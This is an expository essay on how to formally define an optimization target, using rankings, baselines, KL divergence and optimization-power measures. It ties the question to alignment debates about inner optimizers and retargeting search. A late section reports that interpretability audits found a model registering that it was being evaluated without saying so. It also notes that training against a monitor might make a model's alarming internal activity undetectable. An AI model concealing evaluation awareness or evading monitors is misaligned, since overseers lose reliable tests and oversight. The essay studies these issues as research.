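# What it means for something to look optimized for a goal: formal types for optimization targets

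## What the question asks and what an answer must capture

Optimization in mathematics and engineering usually means searching for the input that makes a given quantity as large or as small as possible, such as the shortest delivery route or the lightest bridge that will carry a load. People also use the word in the opposite direction, when they look at a finished thing or watch a process at work and judge that it is optimized for something, without being given the quantity. Biologists talk this way about organs, and researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, do so about trained systems whose goals no programmer wrote down. This second use has no accepted mathematical definition, and there is no agreement even on what kind of mathematical object the "something" is.

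A house key clearly looks optimized for opening one lock, because its notches match that lock's pins and almost any other pattern would leave the door shut. An eye is nearly as clear a case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) recounts that William Paley, writing in 1802, attributed the fit between living things and their purposes to a benevolent Creator, and that Darwin later explained it by natural selection. Both thought the fit needed explaining. A river bed is a harder case. It carries water downhill, and when a rockfall blocks it, the water cuts another channel. Some people would call this optimization and others would not. A pile of sand settles at much the same slope each time it is poured, but hardly anyone would say that it is optimized for anything.

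All these judgments have the form "this is optimized for X", where X is the optimization target. In speech, X is a phrase, such as "opening this lock". As a mathematical object, X might be a set of acceptable outcomes, a ranking of outcomes, a number for each outcome, or something else. Naming X may not be enough. Whether a piece of brass is optimized for opening a lock seems to depend on what other shapes it could have had, and perhaps on how it came to have this one. An answer must therefore say what kind of object X is and what else has to be specified before the sentence is true or false. In *Selection Theorems*, John Wentworth asks much the same about the goals of agents. He notes that theorists commonly represent a goal by a utility function, that this does not seem quite right, and that they differ on whether the function takes as input the outcomes of bets, states of the world, or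 whole trajectories of states.

Dovetail, a research group in agent foundations (the mathematical study of what agents are), says in *Defining optimization* that there is no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system, though people feel that they "know it when they see it". Dovetail's *Optimization* adds that researchers do not agree on what optimization is "either formally or intuitively". A definition has to match an intuition, but researchers' intuitions about optimization differ in borderline cases. Dovetail's *Our research agenda* therefore sets no well-defined criterion of success beyond finding definitions that researchers come to agree on.

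### Type signatures

In computer science, a type signature states what kind of input something takes and what kind of output it gives, without specifying which particular thing it is. AISafety.info's explainer *What are “type signatures”?* illustrates this with simple functions. Adding 3, doubling and subtracting 17 are different functions, but each takes a number and returns a number, so they all have the signature number → number. Counting the letters in a word has the signature word → number.

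Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in agent foundations, proposed (A→O)→A as a first approximation of an agent's type signature, where A is the set of available actions and O the set of outcomes. The function A→O can be read as a belief about what each action would lead to. An agent, on this account, takes such a belief and returns an action, so it acts as it does because of what the action would lead to.

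A small example shows how much this leaves open. Suppose there are two actions, carrying an umbrella and leaving it at home, and three outcomes: dry with free hands, dry with an umbrella to carry, and wet. A belief assigns one outcome to each action, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 possible beliefs. A function of type (A→O)→A picks one of the two actions for each belief, so there are 2⁹ = 512 such functions. One of them always picks the action with the better outcome, ranking dry with free hands first and wet last. Another carries the umbrella whatever the belief. Only 48 of the 512 always choose the better outcome under some strict ranking of the three, because there are six strict rankings and, for each, eight ways to choose actions for the three beliefs where both actions lead to the same outcome. But if the ranking may contain ties, all 512 functions qualify, since any choice is consistent with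 ranking all three outcomes equally.

Garrabrant's signature does not contain X. The agent's goal is implicit in which of the 512 functions the agent is, and the type of an agent differs from the type of an optimization target. The phrase "optimized for" also has a signature. The simplest version takes a thing and an X and returns true or false. A richer version might take what happened, what would have happened otherwise, and an X, and return a number.

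### A marble in a box

This section uses one example to compare the candidates. A box has 16 slots in four rows of four, and a marble is equally likely to be in any of them. Then something tips the box and shakes it, and afterwards the marble is equally likely to be in any of the 4 slots of the bottom row. The bottom slots are numbered 1 to 4, and the others 5 to 16.

An outcome is one way things can turn out, described at a chosen level of detail. Here there are 16 outcomes, one for each slot. A probability distribution assigns each outcome a nonnegative number, and the numbers sum to 1. Before the shaking, every slot has probability 1/16. Afterwards, slots 1 to 4 have probability 1/4 each and the rest have 0. The first distribution is the baseline if it is also the one that would hold without optimization.

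Each bit represents one halving of the number of possibilities. The shaking has narrowed the marble's position from 16 possibilities to 4, which is two halvings, or 2 bits. More generally, an event of probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so a one-in-a-million event carries about 20.

The narrowing need not be as clean as this, and KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) handles the general case. It measures how far one distribution P lies from another distribution Q. For each outcome one takes log₂ of P's probability divided by Q's, and then averages these logarithms using P's probabilities as weights:

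KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)]

If P is the distribution after the shaking and Q is the one before, each of the four lower slots contributes ¼ × log₂(4) = ½ bit, for a total of 2 bits. Swapping P and Q makes the answer infinite, because the old distribution gives slots 5 to 16 nonzero probability and the new one gives them none.

Neither distribution specifies which outcomes are better. A preference ordering does this by ranking them, with ties allowed. The ranking is transitive, so if slot 1 ranks above slot 7 and slot 7 above slot 12, then slot 1 ranks above slot 12. A ranking doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another. A utility function adds this information by giving each outcome a number. Only the relative sizes of the gaps between the numbers are meaningful, so utilities of 0, 1 and 10 represent the same preferences as 5, 7 and 25, which come from doubling each number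 and adding 5.

When chance is involved, the sizes of the gaps in value between outcomes matter as well as their order. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives an example with five outcomes, ranked A < B < C < D < E, and two gambles. The first gamble has a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D, and the second has a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E. The ranking alone doesn't determine which gamble is better. If the utilities of A to E are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, both gambles average 2.4. Raising E's utility to 5 keeps the ranking the same but makes the second gamble better, with an average of 3.0, while lowering it to 3.5 also keeps the ranking but makes the second gamble worse, with an average of 2.1.

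Several objects in this vocabulary could serve as X for the marble, each with its own signature. A set such as {1, 2, 3, 4} takes a slot and returns "in" or "out". A preference ordering takes two slots and returns "better", "worse" or "tied". Utility functions and probability distributions both take a slot and return a number, but they differ in which numbers they allow and in when two functions count as equivalent. All of these can describe the same tendency of the marble to end up low.

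### What a good answer should do

Someone could claim that the sand pile is perfectly optimized for having every grain exactly where it is. The definition of a utility function allows this, because a function that assigns 1 to the history that actually took place and 0 to every other makes that history the best possible one. Dovetail compares this trivial-target objection to an older argument that any sequence of choices maximizes some utility function. In the box, if the marble lands in slot 3, the target "in slot 3" had a baseline probability of 1/16 and scores 4 bits, twice as many as "in the bottom row". It would have scored the same 4 bits if nothing had ever touched the box.

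Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) contains an early form of the worry that any outcome can be called optimized for some target. Any particular string of 30 coin flips has about a one-in-a-billion chance of coming up, so someone could claim that a mind wanted exactly the string that did. Yudkowsky answers that positing a mind with goals is justified only if it shortens the total description of what one observes. Naming the exact string as the target takes 30 bits and saves 30 bits, so the description gets no shorter. The target "low" takes few bits to name and saves 2 bits on each of a hundred separate shakings. Yudkowsky also requires that no simpler account explain the observations equally well. If a coin always lands heads, one can just say so without attributing a wish to it. Dovetail does not regard trivial targets as a serious threat to the project, only as something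 a good definition has to clear up. That seems right, but it means that "utility function over histories" cannot be the whole answer. Every history scores highly on some utility function, so the definition also needs a rule for which functions count.

A good answer should also allow degrees. A worn key that needs jiggling is still optimized for its lock, but less well than a new one. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* takes Claude Shannon's theory of information as its model. "Information" was a vague word until Shannon gave it a measure in bits that works the same way in many settings, and optimization might be ready for a similar measure. One number may not be enough, though. Dovetail's list of measures of strength includes how far the system moves up an ordering, how many bits that is, how fast it happens and how robustly.

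A measure of optimization also depends on the baseline used for comparison. The result in the box counts as 2 bits only because the 16 slots were equally likely. Had the box been tilted all along, the baseline would already put the marble in the bottom row, and the shaking would add no bits. Two objections in the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* concern this choice of baseline. The first is that a person who fully understood a mechanism would expect its result, so to someone who knew everything, nothing would count as an optimizer. The reply is that the measure is of how surprising the result would be if no optimizer were present, which an observer can consider even while knowing that one is. The second objection is harder to answer. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and a baseline that reflects this difference has to come from somewhere. The commenter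 suspects that finding it is the entire problem. One can at least imagine the uncut blank a key was made from, but it is unclear what to remove from a river bed to see the world without the optimization.

A thing can be good at X without having been optimized for X, as noses are good at holding up glasses. Philosophers of biology have studied this distinction for decades in their work on function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most of them want an account of function to help explain things, separate real functions from accidental usefulness, and allow for malfunction, so that a heart that fails to pump is still for pumping. Larry Wright's analysis from the 1970s defines function by a thing's history. The function of a thing is Z if the thing is there because it does Z, and Z results from its being there. This correctly excludes holding up glasses as a function of noses,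 since noses are not there because they do that. But river beds seem to meet the definition, because the channel is there because it carries water, which keeps it scoured, and it carries water because it is there. Robert Cummins instead defined a part's function by what it contributes to the capacities of the whole, and accepted that a heart too damaged to pump lacks the function.

Elliott Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, uses causation to distinguish selection *of* a trait from selection *for* it. There is selection of a trait when its bearers do better on average, and selection for it only when the trait causes them to do better. His example is a toy that sorts marbles through round holes. All the round marbles happen to be red, so only red ones fall through, but the toy selects for shape and not for color. Similarly, suppose only the four lower slots of the box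 are painted red. Shaking now brings the marble to slots that are both low and red, and any definition that uses only the distributions before and after must give "low" and "red" equal credit. To tell them apart, one has to repaint the box and shake it again, or know how the tipping works. If the ordinary intuition is sound here, one must supply facts about causes along with X.

The target should also concern things people care about, not the position of every particle. Yudkowsky gives a physical argument for this. Suppose one switch decides whether the world is saved, and nobody knows which way it is set. Forcing it to the right setting removes one bit of uncertainty about the switch, so by the second law of thermodynamics, a bit of disorder must go somewhere else, such as into a photon of waste heat. This is an improvement only because nobody cares about the photon. If people cared about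 the photon as much as the switch, the second law would rule out optimization. An X must therefore pick out some variables and ignore others. Those variables need not belong to the optimized object. Yudkowsky's example is a Toyota Corolla, which is optimized although few people value it for anything but what it lets them do.

A good answer should not have to specify who or what does the optimizing, because people apply the phrase to trees and evolution as readily as to agents. A tree grows toward light without a belief of type A→O that anyone can point to, and natural selection filters mutations without foresight. The whole physical system that tends toward a small set of states is usually called an "optimizing system", and the part that does the optimizing, if there is one, is called an "optimizer". Dovetail's *Order-theoretic optimization* warns that a system can move up an ordering with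 "no one" inside it to judge what is better. But a definition broad enough to include trees may also include things that hardly anyone would count, such as the cap that keeps water in a bottle.

Finally, a definition that people will put to use must keep its intended meaning when someone optimizes for it. A measure can track a property in ordinary cases but stop tracking it when someone maximizes the measure. For example, if "low" means that a camera shows the marble near the bottom of the picture, then turning the camera upside down works as well as tipping the box. Wentworth calls a mathematical definition that meets this requirement a True Name. His *Why Agent Foundations?* lists what it means for a chunk of the world to do optimization among the field's basic questions.

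## Why alignment theorists treat the question as central

Wentworth wants a definition of optimization because he expects AI developers to need one. In *Why Agent Foundations?* he starts from what he calls a stupid alignment plan, in which people label plans, actions and outcomes as good or bad, and developers train the AI to pursue the good ones. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its outputs, is one version of this plan.

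He sees two ways for it to fail. People sometimes label something bad as good, and training then favors an AI that makes things look good. Or the labels are correct, but the AI learns a goal that matches them only in the situations seen in training. His example of the second failure is humans, who use condoms even though evolution selected them for having descendants. In both cases the AI's results look fine at first, and the serious trouble starts when a capable system optimizes hard for a slightly wrong goal.

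### Proxies that break and definitions that hold

Goodhart's law holds that a proxy for something valuable stops being a good proxy once someone optimizes for it. In the usual story, Soviet planners rewarded a factory for the number of nails it made, and the factory made many tiny, useless nails. When the planners rewarded total weight instead, they got big lumps of steel. Wentworth's modern example is food made to look good on Instagram, which is awkward to eat and tastes mediocre. A powerful AI that optimized for human approval might cause the same failure on a far larger scale, producing a world that looks wonderful to the people rating it but lacks what they value.

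Wentworth disagrees with the many people who conclude that every definition is an imperfect proxy and will eventually break. His counterexample comes from information theory. Engineers building secure equipment that leaks a faint radio signal arrange for the leak to have zero correlation with the signals inside. An adversary can still recover information about those signals using more complicated statistics, because zero correlation rules out only a linear relationship.

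A small case shows how much can get through. Let the internal signal S be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the radio leak R = S². The correlation is zero, because the positive and negative values of S cancel out. But anyone who hears R = 0 knows S exactly. What the engineers needed was zero mutual information, which is a KL divergence:

I(S;R) = KL(P(s,r) ‖ P(s)P(r))

The first distribution gives the actual probability of each pair of values, and the second gives the probability each pair would have if the two signals were independent. In the small case the mutual information is about 0.92 bits. If it were zero, the leak would be independent of the internal signal, and so would anything an adversary could compute from the leak. A cleverer analysis of the leak would therefore not help, though the adversary could still bribe an engineer, since the guarantee covers only the radio.

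Zero mutual information is Wentworth's standard example of a True Name. *The Plan* (2023), an outline of his research program, explains that such a definition doesn't have to be exact. Suppose a measure is within 1 point of the true value for every available option. It can then overrate the option it scores highest by at most 1 point and underrate the truly best option by at most 1, so the option it scores highest is within 2 points of the best. The nail count failed because it was far off for tiny nails, and those were what the factory made. Small errors in an optimization target are therefore tolerable, even if they occur everywhere, as long as there is no large error on any option the optimizer can reach.

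Wentworth would like a True Name of human values, or of something that points to them, to address the problem of bad labels. He would also like True Names of "optimizer" and "goal" to address the problem of learned goals. With these two, developers could inspect a trained system for an inner optimizer, meaning one that arose during training, and compare its goal with the one they intended. The radio example shows that some intuitive concepts have a robust definition, but "goal" may not be one of them. Wentworth's test for a candidate definition is demanding, because someone has to show, by both proof and experiment, that whatever satisfies it also has the other properties people expect of the concept.

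### What a training objective scores

Comparing a learned goal with the intended one is hard because the two can be different kinds of object. Suppose engineers mount the 16-slot box on a motor that can tilt it toward any of its four sides, and the marble rolls straight until it meets a wall. They want a controller that reads the marble's starting slot and picks a tilt that leaves the marble in the bottom row. A controller assigns one of 4 tilts to each of 16 slots, so there are 4¹⁶ possible controllers, or about 4.3 billion. The training objective takes a whole controller and returns the fraction of starting slots from which the marble ends up in the bottom row. A controller that always tilts the box toward the bottom scores 1, and one that always tilts it left scores ¼, because the marble stays in its starting row.

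Suppose training produces a controller that works by search. It predicts where each tilt would move the marble, scores the predicted result, and picks the tilt with the highest score. The training objective has the signature controller → number, while the inner goal, which is the controller's internal scoring function, has the signature state → number, where a state is a state of the box. The statement "The controller learned the training objective" is therefore ill-formed, because read literally it describes a device that ranks controllers instead of states of the box.

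In *Risks from Learned Optimization*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues call an inner optimizer robustly aligned if its goal agrees with the training objective across different kinds of data. *An observation about Hubinger et al.'s framework for learned optimization* objects that the goal and the objective are functions with different inputs, and that nobody has defined "agree" for such functions. It concludes that wherever an inner optimizer appears, developers have to accept a goal they did not design.

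This conclusion seems too strong. One commenter imagines two robots, one that wants to turn the world into paperclips and one that wants to turn it into staples. Each searches over its own actions, and yet their goals plainly conflict, because one can describe both as utility functions over states of the same world. Another commenter shows how to give a training objective and an inner goal a common type. Often the training objective is an average of scores for single outputs:

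f(m) = average over tasks x of u*(x, m(x))

Here m is the controller, x is a starting slot, m(x) is the tilt the controller picks, and u* is 1 if that tilt leaves the marble in the bottom row and 0 otherwise. We can rewrite the inner goal in the same form by giving each tilt the inner score of the state it leads to. Both functions then take a slot and a tilt and return a number, so once their scales match, we can compare them on all 16 × 4 = 64 pairs.

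But the comparison depends on which tasks it includes. In the box with the red bottom row, the inner goals "low" and "red" both match u* on all 64 pairs. If someone paints the top row red and the bottom row gray, however, the red-seeking controller never leaves the marble in the bottom row.

Another objection in the same comments is that a small table of action values, trained until it stops changing, has surely learned its objective. It has in the sense that it picks the best actions. In the box, 81 of the 4.3 billion controllers get a perfect score, and any of them can reasonably be called optimal for the training objective. But this describes their behavior and doesn't imply that they contain a goal, since some of the 81 could be plain lists of tilts.

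### Retargeting the search

If developers could find an inner goal, they might be able to replace it. Wentworth proposes this in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (interpretability is the study of what happens inside trained networks). Developers would find the model's internal concept for the target they want, then find its internal search process and set it to aim at that concept. He guesses that "user intention" would be easier to express in a model's own concepts than "human values". The method would remove the gap between training objective and inner goal, because developers would write the inner goal directly. They would still have to choose the right target, and Wentworth doesn't consider the method robust enough to try on a superintelligence.

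The proposal presupposes a good deal about what a goal is. Garrabrant's (A→O)→A leaves the goal implicit, whereas retargeting needs a search that takes the goal as a separate input, with a signature like

G → ((A→O)→A)

where G is the set of possible goals. In the umbrella example, such a search would accept any ranking of the three outcomes and then act on it. A table with one choice written down for each of the nine beliefs can behave identically for one ranking, but it has no place to insert another.

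The members of G also have to be built from the model's own concepts, so a goal refers to variables in the model's picture of the world. People must be able to translate their concepts into those variables. Wentworth hopes that very different minds converge on many of the same concepts, but in *The Plan* he says that researchers don't yet know which structures inside a network to treat as its units of meaning. The 2025 update of *The Plan* keeps the strategy and reports that he is still looking for a way to make the next theoretical advance. A commenter on the update doubts that "love" or "humor" would be natural concepts for an AI whose mind is built differently from a human's.

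Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gave the main objection in the comments on the original proposal. He thinks the systems that matter will probably not run a retargetable search. The claim that they will is a specific one about how intelligence works, and he argues that people know too little about that to be confident in it. Search also takes a lot of computation. A model limited to 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations can't consider 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might consider ten, or a million, and the result then depends mostly on how it came up with those plans. If its methods for generating plans are specific to the old goal, changing the goal may accomplish little.

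Wentworth answered that a search can generate its own shortcuts. For example, a search for a path through a maze can ignore the walls and use straight-line distance to estimate which paths are promising. That shortcut depends on the maze but works for any destination. He expects trained systems to rely on many such shortcuts and to call the same search repeatedly on smaller problems, so developers would need to retarget only the outermost call. Shah granted that a learned program could plausibly have this structure, but he still expected real systems to be closely tuned to their training domains, with search in a minor role.

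Another commenter pointed to the chess program Stockfish, which speeds up its search with rules for judging which positions are likely to win. Someone who wanted it to collect as many pawns as possible would have to discard those rules and its tables of solved endgames. The retargeted program might work, but much less well than one built to collect pawns. How much this matters depends on whether retargeted AIs would have to compete with unmodified ones.

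The two also disagreed about whether one could retarget an adult human's search, given full ability to read and edit the brain. Shah doubted it, but Wentworth thought one could, and pointed to a colleague whose job had included housing 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. Language models similarly take on many kinds of tasks described in words, which is some evidence for flexible search. But a prompt can change the task without revealing where in the network the goal is, or whether there is a separate goal at all.

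Shah also prefers methods that still work when interpretability tools are poor. In debate, where AI systems argue against each other, a debater might expose a dangerous plan even if it can show only which of its opponent's neurons are active. Retargeting can't use such partial information, because it requires identifying both the goal and the search.

### Whether alignment needs the definition

Wentworth acknowledges that developers might also find a good method by accident. Competition and reputation got customers decent nails long before anyone had a mathematical theory of markets, and the one-time pad, a cipher that uses a random key once, was intuitively secure before anyone could prove it. He replies that people also got markets and encryption wrong many times, often with disastrous results, because it is hard to tell which parts of a working arrangement are essential. He argues that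 without the right definition, developers who got alignment wrong would not know until too late, since the failures he worries about look fine at first. This reply is strongest if the first serious failure is irreversible. If developers get many chances to notice and correct mistakes, the history of markets and encryption is more encouraging.

So far, developers have managed without the definition. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger, posting as evhub, judged most current language models "pretty well aligned", though he remained very worried about future ones. Theorists who share that worry argue that results from experiments on today's systems may not apply to later ones. In the comments on *agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy* (2026), one of them notes that nobody can experiment on a superintelligence that doesn't exist, and that an advanced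 AI might invent a new kind of AI unlike any available to study today. Another commenter replies that present systems are still informative, because the kind of superintelligence that arrives will probably depend on the path developers take.

The post describes theories built on other theories as "castles in the sky" with little predictive power. One commenter gives agent foundations as an example. The field is supposed to apply to any agent, and machines have been able to at least simulate agency since 2022, but the commenter says hardly anyone has used its mathematics to study how ChatGPT or Gemini updates its beliefs.

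Some theorists don't accept that experiments are relevant. In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) finds it hard to think of an experiment that would bear on the work, and compares the field to the theory of computation. Altair explains that Archimedes could not have worked out that theory because he lacked the experiences that would have pointed him to the right concepts. But once people had a good definition of computation, they could prove a great deal without making further observations.

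An anonymous commenter on the post argued that for every mathematical model that captures something real, vastly more look just as elegant but don't, and only evidence can separate them. The commenter noted that humans and current AI models are both available as test cases, and added that computation may be unusual in having such a neat definition. Another commenter, aysja, answered that Turing machines and information theory came from mathematical and philosophical thinking, and that most experiments lead nowhere too. The first commenter replied that successful theories lasted because scientists went on to test them.

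The critic seems to have the stronger argument about optimization targets. No experiment can settle whether a river bed is optimized for carrying water. But if someone builds a small network to search for a known goal, a proposed definition of "goal" should correctly identify that goal, and a definition that fails this test is not ready for use on a large model.

In June 2026 the dispute turned to whether the field has a coherent subject. *Bunk in AF*, a post in Fernand0's series *Toward a paradigm for agent foundations*, argues that either agent foundations is possible as a non-empirical field or it doesn't really exist, so asking for "more empirical grounding" is meaningless. Supporters and skeptics can agree that much of the existing work is bunk but disagree about whether that is a reason to give up on the field or the false starts of a young one. Fernand0's two options leave out a stage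 that Altair's comparison includes, in which people may need experience to find the right definition even if they can later prove theorems about it without any.

*Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations*, from the same month, observes that none of the field's progress makes its goal feel closer, but that nobody has shown the goal to be unreachable. It proposes settling the matter as Immanuel Kant did when he sorted the possible concepts of God into three and argued that none had enough content to support a proof of God's existence. A critic of agent foundations could likewise list every level of abstraction at which agency might be defined and try to show that none supports the theorems alignment needs. Computation would pass such a test, because the abstract definition of a Turing machine is enough to prove that it can compute exactly the same things as the lambda calculus, a formal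 system that looks quite different. Nobody has carried out the test for agency, and the author has since marked the post as incoherent and under major revision.

### Inspecting real models in late 2026

Researchers can now learn useful things from a large model's internals without a definition of a goal. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one module to describe a model's internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, auditors used the method to find cases in which the model's internal activity registered that it was being evaluated but its output did not mention this. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved tool for reading concepts from a model's intermediate layers,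 including intermediate steps in its reasoning.

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full account of the mechanisms inside neural networks. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) reports that the team now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their outputs may catch fewer problems. Investigators also need to know what a model was "thinking" when it misbehaved. A full account has proved difficult, but translating internal activity into text works well enough that Anthropic uses such tools in monitoring. Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

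This record favors the view that useful alignment work can proceed without a True Name of "goal". The auditors of Claude Opus 4.6 learned something relevant to safety and needed only ordinary judgment to interpret it. The record also makes retargeting look distant, since that method requires precise knowledge of at least some of a model's machinery. But it isn't evidence against Wentworth's claim about what developers will need later. The new tools can detect that a model has registered a test, but they don't find a search process or the goal it takes as input. The difficulty of explaining a whole network also doesn't confirm Shah's expectation that it contains no separate goal.

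The text descriptions are also proxies. Training rewards a description when the second module can reconstruct the activity from it, not directly for being true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions nevertheless became more informative over training, and they confirmed their case studies by independent methods. That is good evidence about models that nobody has optimized against the tool. If developers trained a model until its monitor stopped raising alarms, the model might have nothing alarming left to detect, or its internal activity might no longer translate into alarming descriptions. Lindsey's team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary defense.

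## A ranking of outcomes with a baseline (Yudkowsky)

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a passenger whose friend is driving through an unfamiliar city. The passenger can't guess which way the car will turn at the next corner, but can be confident that it will reach the airport. Yudkowsky finds this a strange sort of knowledge, because people usually predict a process by starting from its present state and working forward. The passenger predicts the end of the drive without predicting any of the steps, and would make the same prediction if the friend lived in another part of town. The passenger only needs to know that the friend wants to get to the airport and can find the way.

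His other example is a chess game between Garry Kasparov and a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky plays too badly to tell the two apart by their moves, and in any position he would guess the same move for either. Believing that Kasparov is better therefore doesn't change his predictions about moves, but it does lead him to assign more probability to final positions that Kasparov has won.

Some commenters doubted that this was remarkable, since a pinball's path is also hard to predict, yet everyone knows the ball ends up in the drain. One reply was that the odds of each bounce are enough to work out where the ball will go, whereas predicting Kasparov's win requires knowing that he is trying to win. Exact odds for his move in every possible position would also be enough in principle, but nobody has them. Another commenter pointed out that a thermostat set to 20°C allows the same kind of prediction,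 since the room will stay near 20°C although nobody can say when the heating will come on. Yudkowsky wanted the idea to cover more than minds anyway, and he applies it to natural selection.

### The measure

*Measuring Optimization Power* turns this into a number. The optimization target X is a preference ordering over outcomes, and the other ingredient is a baseline. One takes the outcome x that actually happened, adds up the baseline probabilities of all outcomes that rank at least as high, and takes minus the base-2 logarithm of the sum:

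OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome that ranks at least as high as x)

Suppose there are eight equally likely outcomes and the second best happens. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the probability of doing at least that well is 1/4 and the score is 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits and the worst 0. For the marble, let the four lower slots tie for first place and the other twelve tie for last. A marble in any lower slot then scores −log₂(4/16) = 2 bits.

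KL divergence also gave 2 bits for the marble, but it measures how much the distribution changed from the baseline and ignores the ranking. If the shaking always left the marble in slot 1, the KL divergence would rise to 4 bits, while Yudkowsky's measure would stay at 2 because this ranking puts slot 1 no higher than slots 2 to 4. If the marble always ended in the top row, the KL divergence would be 2 bits again, but Yudkowsky's measure would be 0.

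The measure also distinguishes degrees of success. Suppose a house key has five cuts, each at one of eight depths, giving 8⁵ = 32,768 possible patterns. If only one pattern opens the lock smoothly, a key with that pattern scores 15 bits. If seven more patterns open it after some jiggling, a worn key with one of those patterns scores log₂(32,768/8) = 12 bits, since eight patterns work at least that well.

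However, the average score is above zero even without optimization. With the two-level ranking, an untouched marble scores 2 bits a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of ½ bit. If we instead rank all 16 slots strictly from 1 to 16, the untouched marble averages 1.23 bits and the shaken one 2.85. A finer ranking raises both scores, so a score means little until we compare it with the scores the same ranking gives under the baseline.

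Bits add up across independent events, so a machine's total grows when it repeats a task. One commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagines a machine that solves a puzzle with eight states. Each solution counts for 3 bits, so two solutions count for 6, although the machine is no stronger the second time. The commenter suggests calling the total the optimization pressure exerted and reserving "optimization power" for the average score per run. Yudkowsky describes something similar in the chess computer Deep Blue, which was a single feat of optimization for its programmers but had to optimize each game separately.

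Yudkowsky allows the baseline to be a simple count of possible outcomes, but adding irrelevant outcomes can inflate a score based on a count. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggests adding a huge number of outcomes in which the laws of physics break and ranking them all at the bottom. Everyone would then count as a superb optimizer just because the laws of physics held. In the box, adding 48 slots that the marble can't reach would raise its score from 2 bits to log₂(64/4) = 4. If the baseline is a probability distribution, the unreachable slots have probability 0 and the score stays at 2. That is a good reason to use probabilities, but we then need a way to choose them. *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) raises the same problem with the common explanation that a 20-bit solution is one that would take a million random tries to find, since it's unclear what counts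 as a random try.

### Whether a ranking is enough

Alex Altair argues in the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* that optimization is the movement of a system's state up an ordering, and that utility functions belong to the narrower subject of agents. Agents need utility functions to choose between gambles, but other optimization processes never make such choices. Gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, adjusts numbers in whatever direction lowers an error. In natural selection, mutations occur and some of the mutants die. Altair reports never having needed to put weights on the ordering to understand either process.

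Another commenter wondered whether weights might still be useful. If a ball rolling down a hill gets stuck in a large hole twice as often as in a medium one and ten times as often as in a small one, one could give the holes values in those proportions. But the commenter saw that this is circular, because it derives the target from what the ball does and then scores the ball against that target.

A more serious difficulty is comparing two optimizers whose results vary. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) describes one agent that gets the best outcome half the time and the third best otherwise, and another that gets either the second best or the fourth best. If the second agent gets the second best outcome 90% of the time, the ranking alone doesn't determine which agent does better. Yudkowsky's measure does, because it gives each outcome a number of bits, which can be averaged.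 Let the outcomes be the rows of the box, with the bottom row best. From the bottom up, the rows score 2, 1, 0.42 and 0 bits, so the first agent averages 1.21 bits and the second 0.9.

The bits therefore serve as a utility function, but the gaps between outcomes depend on the baseline instead of on anyone's preferences. Suppose the untouched marble had probability 5/8 of lying in the third row from the bottom and 1/8 of lying in each of the others. The rows would then score 3, 2, 0.19 and 0 bits, and the second agent would win by 1.8 bits to 1.6, even though the ranking of the rows is the same. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* concludes that measuring optimizers in a world with chance leads back to maximizing a numerical value, and that this casts doubt on the usefulness of a purely ordinal account.

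I think the problem is less serious than that. X can still be just a ranking, since "optimized for being low" doesn't seem to specify how much better one row is than the next. But a ranking alone can't measure how strongly something is optimized. Dovetail, which also bases its definition on orderings, acknowledges that an ordering shows whether a system is moving up, but that comparing the strength of two systems usually takes more structure, such as a probability measure.

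### Altair's version for trajectories

Altair works with deterministic systems, in which each state leads to exactly one next state. The series of states that follows from a given start is a trajectory. Yudkowsky's number, applied to a single state, becomes its "absolute optimization". The optimization that happens between two states is the difference of their scores:

Ω(y|x) = OP(y) − OP(x)

If the box leans toward its bottom side, the marble rolls down one row per step. A marble that starts in the top row goes from 0 bits to 2 in three steps, which is 2 bits of optimization. Because this measure is a difference, a marble that stays where it is gets 0 and one that moves up the box gets a negative number. In *Draft: The optimization toolbox* (2023), Altair proposes reserving the word "power" for bits per unit of time, by analogy with physics. The marble that rolls down from the top row would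 then have a power of ⅔ of a bit per step. A trajectory can also fall in the ordering before it rises. An agent that saves for years may look worse than an idle one until it starts to spend, because a state's rank doesn't depend on what the state will lead to.

Some systems move up an ordering wherever they start. Altair's "counterfactual optimization" corrects for this by subtracting the average Ω over a chosen set of starting states from the Ω of the trajectory being measured. If the set contains the 16 possible slots in the leaning box, the average is 1.15 bits, because marbles that start low have little room to improve. The corrected score for the marble from the top row is 2 − 1.15 = 0.85 bits. The corrected scores over all 16 slots necessarily average 0, so by this standard the leaning box as a whole does no optimizing.

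The answer changes if a starting state also includes which of four directions the box leans, which enlarges the set to 64 states. Some of these boxes carry the marble up or sideways, and the average of Ω falls to 0.07 bits. The marble from the top row now keeps 1.93 bits, and the marbles in the box that leans downward average 1.07. Whether the leaning box optimizes for "low" therefore depends on whether the comparison includes boxes that lean other ways. Similarly, a river bed does little optimizing compared with other courses for water on the same hillside, but a good deal compared with other ways the land could have lain.

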